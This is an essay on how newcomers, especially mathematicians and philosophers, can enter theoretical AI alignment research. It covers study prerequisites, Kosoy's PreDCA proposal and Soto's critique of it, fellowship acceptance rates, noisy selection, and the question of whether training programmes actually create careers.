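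The courses serve philosophers poorly. Iliad's typical student has a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and the other courses also assume mathematical skill or at least teach in mathematical terms. Soto wrote for philosophers too, and his remark about people who struggle with linear algebra applies to many of them. For those who want to do more than conceptual research, linear algebra and probability are the obvious places to start.

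Readers don't need to finish the list before they start thinking about alignment. One researcher thinks Wentworth's guide puts too much background before any contact with the problem. They would learn the obvious prerequisites (for them, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and pick up the rest when they need it for a problem. The aim is to start posing and solving small problems as soon as possible, because each one reveals gaps in their knowledge.

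### Borrowed views and fresh eyes

Soto's advisers gave him opposite answers about how much to learn from other alignment researchers. Some told newcomers to adopt a senior researcher's view of the problem and work from there. This supplies tools that would take years to develop alone and teaches general research skills. They thought this carried little risk, because the field encourages criticism and juniors eventually form their own views. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute similarly advised absorbing the outlook of senior people and beginning by extending something they had started.

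Soto tried this in public in November 2022, two months after his guide. He published a distillation (a shorter, clearer account) of Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and then *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. Both came out of his application to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with research mentors.

An AI built according to PreDCA would work out who made it and what they want. To tell whether a program is running somewhere in the world, it would consider how the world would differ if the program had a different output. If a robot would turn left when the program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the AI infers that the program is running. Some programs, including human minds, are agents, and the AI infers their goals from their behaviour, preferring simple explanations. In Soto's example, Alice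 takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "She wants red things" is a simpler explanation than a goal that lists the four items in order.

The AI then looks for every agent that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who pressed the start button, but also a cat that could have bitten through the power cable. The AI picks out the person and pursues the goals that explain what that person did before the AI existed. This removes an incentive to manipulate people that is common in such designs, because the AI can change people's future behaviour but not their past behaviour.

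Soto's critique accepted Kosoy's framework and looked for cases where it gives the wrong answer. In one example, one program tries to prove a set of axioms inconsistent and another tries to prove the same set consistent. If one succeeds, the other never will. An AI that understands this will conclude that if either program's output were different, the other's would be too. So even if only one is running, Kosoy's test for running programs detects both, because it picks out programs whose outputs the world contains information about. Soto doubted that a patch would help, since the framework's appeal is that it should handle such cases naturally. He also noted that the AI could only value computations positively, so it would always want more of them to run.

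This example shows how borrowing a view can help a newcomer. Soto, a logic student with a few months in the field, found precise things to say about a very technical proposal, and Kosoy answered him in the comments. It also shows the limits of borrowing, since he had understood and sharpened an existing line of work without finding a new one. He wrote that Kosoy was surely aware of the problems, and he took several of them from her own remarks.

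The other group of advisers, who were more pessimistic about current research, told newcomers to look at the core problem from a distance and develop their own ideas. Soto saw that they were hoping one newcomer in a great many would find a drastically better approach, rather than expecting good average output.

To see why that can make sense, suppose each newcomer who starts afresh has a 1 in 200 chance of a breakthrough and otherwise produces nothing. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. The field might gladly accept those odds, even though each person has a 99.5% chance of failure. The 39% figure holds only if their chances are independent. People who all adopt the same senior researcher's view will tend to fail together if it is wrong, which is a better argument for starting afresh than any supposed advantage of ignorance.

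Inherited assumptions can be doubtful. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. Iliad uses this example in its teaching materials to argue that any agent which reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a consistent scale of preferences. When Iliad released the materials, a commenter who had published a well-known objection to this argument was surprised to see it there. A student who learned the subject only from the course might never have thought to question the argument.

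Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the second author of the logical induction paper, makes the strongest case for independence in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. After about ten years on the problem, he thinks nobody is close to a solution. He also thinks the field hasn't even stated its important problems well, so nobody can learn them by reading. He recommends little beyond a few of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writings. Instead, he says newcomers should invent and break proposals, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He wants them to attack mainly complete plans for safe AI, because people who study only a component may not notice that a plan has moved the hard part somewhere else. Soto also values seeing the whole problem.

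Soto still tells newcomers to study what others have learned, while deferring to them as little as possible. He also warns against lazy originality, where people ask "what even is alignment?" because that is the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid hearing what a more experienced researcher is trying to tell them.

The LessWrong question *Under what circumstances is “don’t look at existing research” good advice?* quotes a researcher who thinks about a problem alone before reading existing work, which they expect to be confused. The researcher considers this reasonable in alignment but not in physics or abstract algebra. Someone who tries to invent physics without studying it usually becomes a crank. The researcher suggests that independent thought is much more useful where people still have to find the right formal concepts than where they can work from agreed axioms. A field's age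 is a poor guide to whether this approach will help, since philosophy is old and still benefits from it.

That distinction settles much of the dispute. Nobody should reinvent linear algebra or Löb's theorem, and a newcomer who spends a month rediscovering a known impossibility proof has wasted that month. But it is still unclear whether "agent" or "honest reporter" is the right concept, and on questions like these a newcomer loses little by thinking for a few days before reading. Reading first is riskier, because an idea is hard to forget once it has shaped how someone sees the problem. After those few days the newcomer should read, preferably people who disagree with one another.

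Benson-Tilsen admits that people who work on the hardest questions will probably get less funding, mentoring and collaboration, because outsiders can't easily see the point of the work. He has advised perhaps ten people to take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment entirely from scratch, and do more if they make progress. This approach may have worked for him and for a colleague who also ended up at MIRI, but he doesn't know whether it has worked for anyone he advised. He guesses that most people who try it adopt the opinions held at their workplace.

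## How to get in: universities, programmes and independent research

Soto's advisers thought that most research skills are very hard to learn alone, including independence, resourcefulness and "research taste", the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing. Theorists need another person's judgement more than experimenters do, because their work gives them so little feedback. Soto says they can find such a person through a PhD, a mentoring programme, a private organisation or an informal arrangement with a researcher.

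Charlie Rogers-Smith had ranked some of these options a few months earlier in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). For conceptual research, working closely with a strong researcher in the field is probably better than a PhD, and a good PhD is probably better than working independently. The exception is a PhD whose supervisor is outstanding or shares the worry about AI. Rogers-Smith apologised for not knowing much about theory, so the ranking is an informed guess, but it suggests considering the supervisor before the institution.

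### A PhD, in alignment or in something else

A PhD offers several years of training and, with luck, a supervisor who has time to correct the student's work. At best, the student learns to set an alignment agenda and carry it out. Some of Soto's advisers complained about bureaucracy, teaching duties and incentives to avoid promising ideas that are too far from mainstream research. Others played down these problems, or said the field needs a presence in universities to gain influence and recruits. Rogers-Smith adds that many people start a PhD because it is the default for good students, and then burn out.

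The biggest drawback of a PhD is the time it takes. If AI as capable as people is five years away, a PhD student will probably do no useful work before it arrives. The delay matters much less if such AI is fifteen years away. A four-year PhD that begins in autumn 2027 ends in 2031. Anyone who expects the decisive years to come sooner needs a PhD that leaves time for alignment research from the start, or another route.

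Soto's advisers also disagreed about what to study. The applied researchers tended to rank a good PhD in computer science or machine learning highest, whatever its topic. The theorists cared more about intellectual training and free time, so they were happy with mathematics or decision theory, though some thought any job that left more time for alignment would be even better. Each group was probably describing the training its own work requires, so someone who has settled on theory has more reason to listen to the theorists.

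Rogers-Smith considers a theory PhD at CHAI a great bet. Otherwise, a student could look for an open-minded supervisor who publishes at the main conferences on theoretical computer science or learning theory. The supervisor may accept a mathematical topic related to alignment if they think it's publishable. They probably won't accept conceptual alignment work, so the student would have to do that in the evenings.

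### Programmes have grown, mostly for experimenters

In 2022 Rogers-Smith found theorists scattered across universities and a few small organisations, or working on grants, and knew of junior theoretical posts only at ARC. Soto likewise wrote that theoretical careers tend to feel like creating your own path.

MATS was already an exception. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors, some from ARC and MIRI. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows get money, housing and a few months of mentoring from an experienced researcher, and they don't need a doctorate. MATS reported that only 10% of the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme had one.

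Applications to MATS grew much faster than places. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, but 4.3% of those who began an application in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Assuming nearly everyone accepted their offer, the number of applicants rose from under a hundred to more than two thousand. Over the same years, MATS moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors. One newcomer with no technical background said it was very hard to find a mentor who would let them simply think about intelligence, since most seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

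| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026, everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| MATS, summer 2026, applicants who chose theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Dovetail fellowship in agent foundations | 14 | 3 | 21% |

The MATS figures in the table come from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 unsigned analyses of MATS application data generated in May 2026. The analyses are on a separate website from MATS's own. No MATS publication seems to give the same numbers, though the total is consistent with the cohort size MATS announced.

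The 36 offers may not all be for places in theory, because applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 19 had not, so at least 17 of the 36 had also chosen empirical work. Experimenters may have picked them.

The Iliad Intensive was much easier to enter in April 2026, but the share of applicants accepted may since have fallen, because *What is the Iliad Intensive?* was written partly to attract more applicants. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) advertised four more Intensives between August and November, in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a three-month mentored fellowship with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) then opened three further fellowships, starting in October, November and December, because "timelines are short". The fellowship is for people who might otherwise be doing a doctorate, but Iliad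 does not require one.

A mathematician in 2026 therefore has a recognisable route into theoretical AI safety, with a month of instruction followed by three months with a mentor. The route after that is much less clear, and a philosopher without strong mathematics still has few comparable options.

Three months is also very short for theory. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small group that paid four people $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant. The fellows spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, just as a previous group had. They produced four explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. The organiser thought experimental projects can often produce a paper in three months because even a disappointing experiment gives the researcher something to write up. The organiser extended the fellowship by four months.

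Fellows may not think slowly even when their mentor wants them to, because their next job depends on having something to show. One MATS mentor, whose own internship had largely been three months of sitting and thinking, began choosing people who seemed happy to do the same.

### Working alone, with an hour of help a week

Soto suggests a less conventional way to find a mentor, which is to read one researcher's agenda, think about it, and send them a short account of how you understand it and how you could help. They might agree to talk for an hour a week, and with their endorsement you can ask a funder for a few months' pay. He advises against asking busy, well-known researchers for general advice that almost anyone in the field could give. A specific question that is quick to read and answer is more likely to get a reply, and he was pleasantly surprised by how many prominent people answered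 his.

Independent researchers can give all their time to alignment and don't have to please a department. Some of Soto's advisers recommended independent research even to people straight out of a first degree. Others pointed out that most independent researchers have already done academic research in another field, which may partly explain why they do well. Newcomers also compete for grants with people who have spent years in a PhD.

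The main danger is going wrong for a long time without noticing. In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, but he tells those without one to choose research with fast feedback, which most theory lacks. Dovetail's organiser writes that after three years of research they had received a grant, attracted collaborators and been invited to conferences, but had "not produced a result". Grants and invitations are some evidence of ability, but the organiser thought other people had repeatedly received them without making good use of them.

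Soto advises publishing early. Writing clarifies ideas, attracts criticism and gives people something to cite in later applications, so he tells those in doubt to post. Andrew Critch instead advises junior researchers to build up their own skills first, and to consume more than they produce early in their careers. One reader objected that some students absorb material very well but get completely lost when they have to find a problem that nobody has written about. Writing a distillation fits both Soto's and Critch's advice, since the writer has to study someone else's work closely and ends up with something to publish. Soto's account of Kosoy's proposal was a distillation, and his critique followed from it.

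The people around a researcher can supply some of the missing feedback. Soto's advisers agreed that surroundings matter more than most newcomers think. Some recommended moving to Berkeley if possible, while others thought any lively intellectual environment would do, including a university department with one friend willing to discuss alignment. Moving is less risky now that a newcomer can spend a month in London or Berkeley at a programme's expense before deciding.

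### What Soto did next

Soto himself combined several of these routes. According to his CV from about 2024, he was at MATS from winter 2022 to spring 2023, during his logic master's, studying safety guarantees for language model training. He also received a grant for independent research from two nonprofits, AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund. In summer 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a research fellowship since renamed PrincInt, and worked with Abram Demski of MIRI on decision theory. They looked for algorithms for agents that act on the plan they would have chosen before learning certain facts, including mathematical facts.

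That October he moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he modelled how multiple AI agents might interact and how to prevent damaging conflict between them. He also worked with Owain Evans on self-awareness in AI systems. By April 2025 he was advising on safety protocols at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to SCAI (2025), a Singapore conference on AI that lists him as a contributor.

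Soto had a job in the field within three years of writing the guide, and his CV lists no PhD. But he had ranked first of about 20 students in his master's year and had written research papers in logic, and he entered MATS when it was far less selective. His case shows that a strong student could succeed by this route in 2022, but we can't infer from it how often students did.

He also gradually moved away from theory, starting in decision theory, then working on risk models, then researching AI systems themselves, and then advising companies and regulators. This fits his claim that starting in theory doesn't prevent anyone from doing applied work later. It would also fit a shortage of long-term jobs in theory, or a change of mind about what was useful, and his CV doesn't show why he moved.

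### What makes someone hireable

Soto found that some employers were satisfied with a record of non-trivial mathematics, even on unrelated topics, while others also expected some understanding of alignment. Iliad still selects on "estimated mathematical strength". Elsewhere, personal recommendations seem to matter more than Soto's list suggests.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees had plenty of junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. The strongest evidence for a candidate was that the interviewee had worked with them, or that a trusted colleague had and recommended them. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a less obvious drawback of a PhD far from alignment, and a good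 reason to do at least one project with somebody the field knows.

Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments, which would favour theorists. But this is a forecast, and MATS had not formally checked how its similar 2024 report had turned out.

Choosing among applicants is hard even with a lot of information. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another of the unsigned analyses, compares MATS fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. It reports R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for; an R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

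| MATS cohort | Fellows | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 |

The accompanying text puts the share below 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. Even these figures may be too high, because a model with *k* predictors and *n* people will on average reach an R² of *k*/(*n* − 1) on pure noise. With eight predictors and 60 fellows, that is about 0.14.

However, the comparison includes only people who got in. Height is a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball team because everyone there is tall, even though it strongly affects who makes the team. The same problem affects the most striking claim in the overview of these analyses, that a coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. If MATS used the test to choose fellows, the relation would look weaker among those it chose. The figures are good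 evidence that nobody can make fine distinctions among the better candidates. They don't show that applications fail to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and they don't give separate results for theorists.

A senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers also support this. When he rated them again later, the average score had hardly changed, but the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. Of the two who turned out strongest, he had first rated one "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

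### Applying everywhere

If selection is this noisy, it makes sense to apply more than once. If decisions were independent, ten applications with a 4.3% chance each would give about a 36% chance of at least one place (1 − 0.957^10). They aren't independent, because programmes look for similar things. Suppose instead that half of all applicants have an 8.6% chance each time and the other half have none. Over ten applications, those in the first half would have a 59% chance of a place. After ten rejections, someone who began with no idea which half they were in should still see a 29% chance that they are in the first. Because rejections are such weak evidence, someone can reasonably keep applying for a long time and still be wasting their effort.

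*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* accepts that it can be rational for someone who cares a great deal about having a direct impact to attempt the move, even if they will probably fail. The field may gain much less from the attempt, because another applicant doesn't create another place. An extra applicant can add only the difference between the person chosen and the next best candidate.

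Soto wrote that applying is "certainly worth the cost". He is probably right about the forms themselves, since MATS's general application takes one or two hours and Iliad's about ten minutes. Putting the rest of life on hold is harder. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who prioritised applications for about seven months in 2025 and found it discouraging. It advises others in that position to start doing the work instead, provided they can motivate themselves and have savings. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by someone MATS had rejected before, similarly concludes that more research experience would have helped more than applying to more mentors.

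*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a failed attempt to switch by someone with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and experience as a software developer. It warns against relying on one story and recommends looking for a good survey of people who have tried. Until someone carries out such a survey, the safest version of Soto's advice is the one he wrote, which is to apply while continuing with another plan.

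### The case against a closed circle

Soto tells newcomers to look for teams connected with effective altruism. Many other academics study topics that sound like alignment, such as how to give machines values, but usually without worrying about AI far more capable than people. He thinks newcomers are most likely to do relevant work among people who share that worry.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how safety research has moved out of universities and increasingly into AI companies. Commenters on Transformer's site took from it that the field lacks independent review, and that people who only talk to those who share their assumptions never learn to persuade anyone else.

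Hiring by trusted recommendation can make this worse. In the MATS data, references from AI safety organisations were the type most strongly linked to a mentor wanting an applicant. In the one cohort that also had performance data, *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found a modest link between these references and performance, most of which disappeared after controlling for other parts of the application. Such references may therefore influence selection more than they should, though one cohort isn't enough to be sure.

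Soto's reason for preferring these teams still holds, because a mathematician with no interest in advanced AI can check a proof but may not notice that the theorem is irrelevant. Colleagues who share a newcomer's worries can help choose the problem, but they may also share the mistaken assumptions behind it. A theorist would benefit from both kinds of reader. Dovetail's organiser thinks the field is wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and Iliad is helping to start an alignment journal.

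### Whether programmes make careers

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It selects people who were likely to do well anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many of them would have entered the field without it. In an earlier survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might well have found another way in. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected.

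A programme adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Surveys of fellows can at best address the first condition. Even when neither condition holds, a programme may help fellows get there sooner or save employers the work of sorting through candidates, which has some value.

The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so any later difference in their careers would be largely due to the programme. The programmes already have the scores, and much of the career information is public. Each cohort is small, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data.

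Supporters of the programmes object that most of the benefit may come from a few exceptional fellows, who are well above the cut-off. The head of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. The specialist answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A comparison at the cut-off would measure how much borderline applicants lose by being turned away, but not a programme's overall value.
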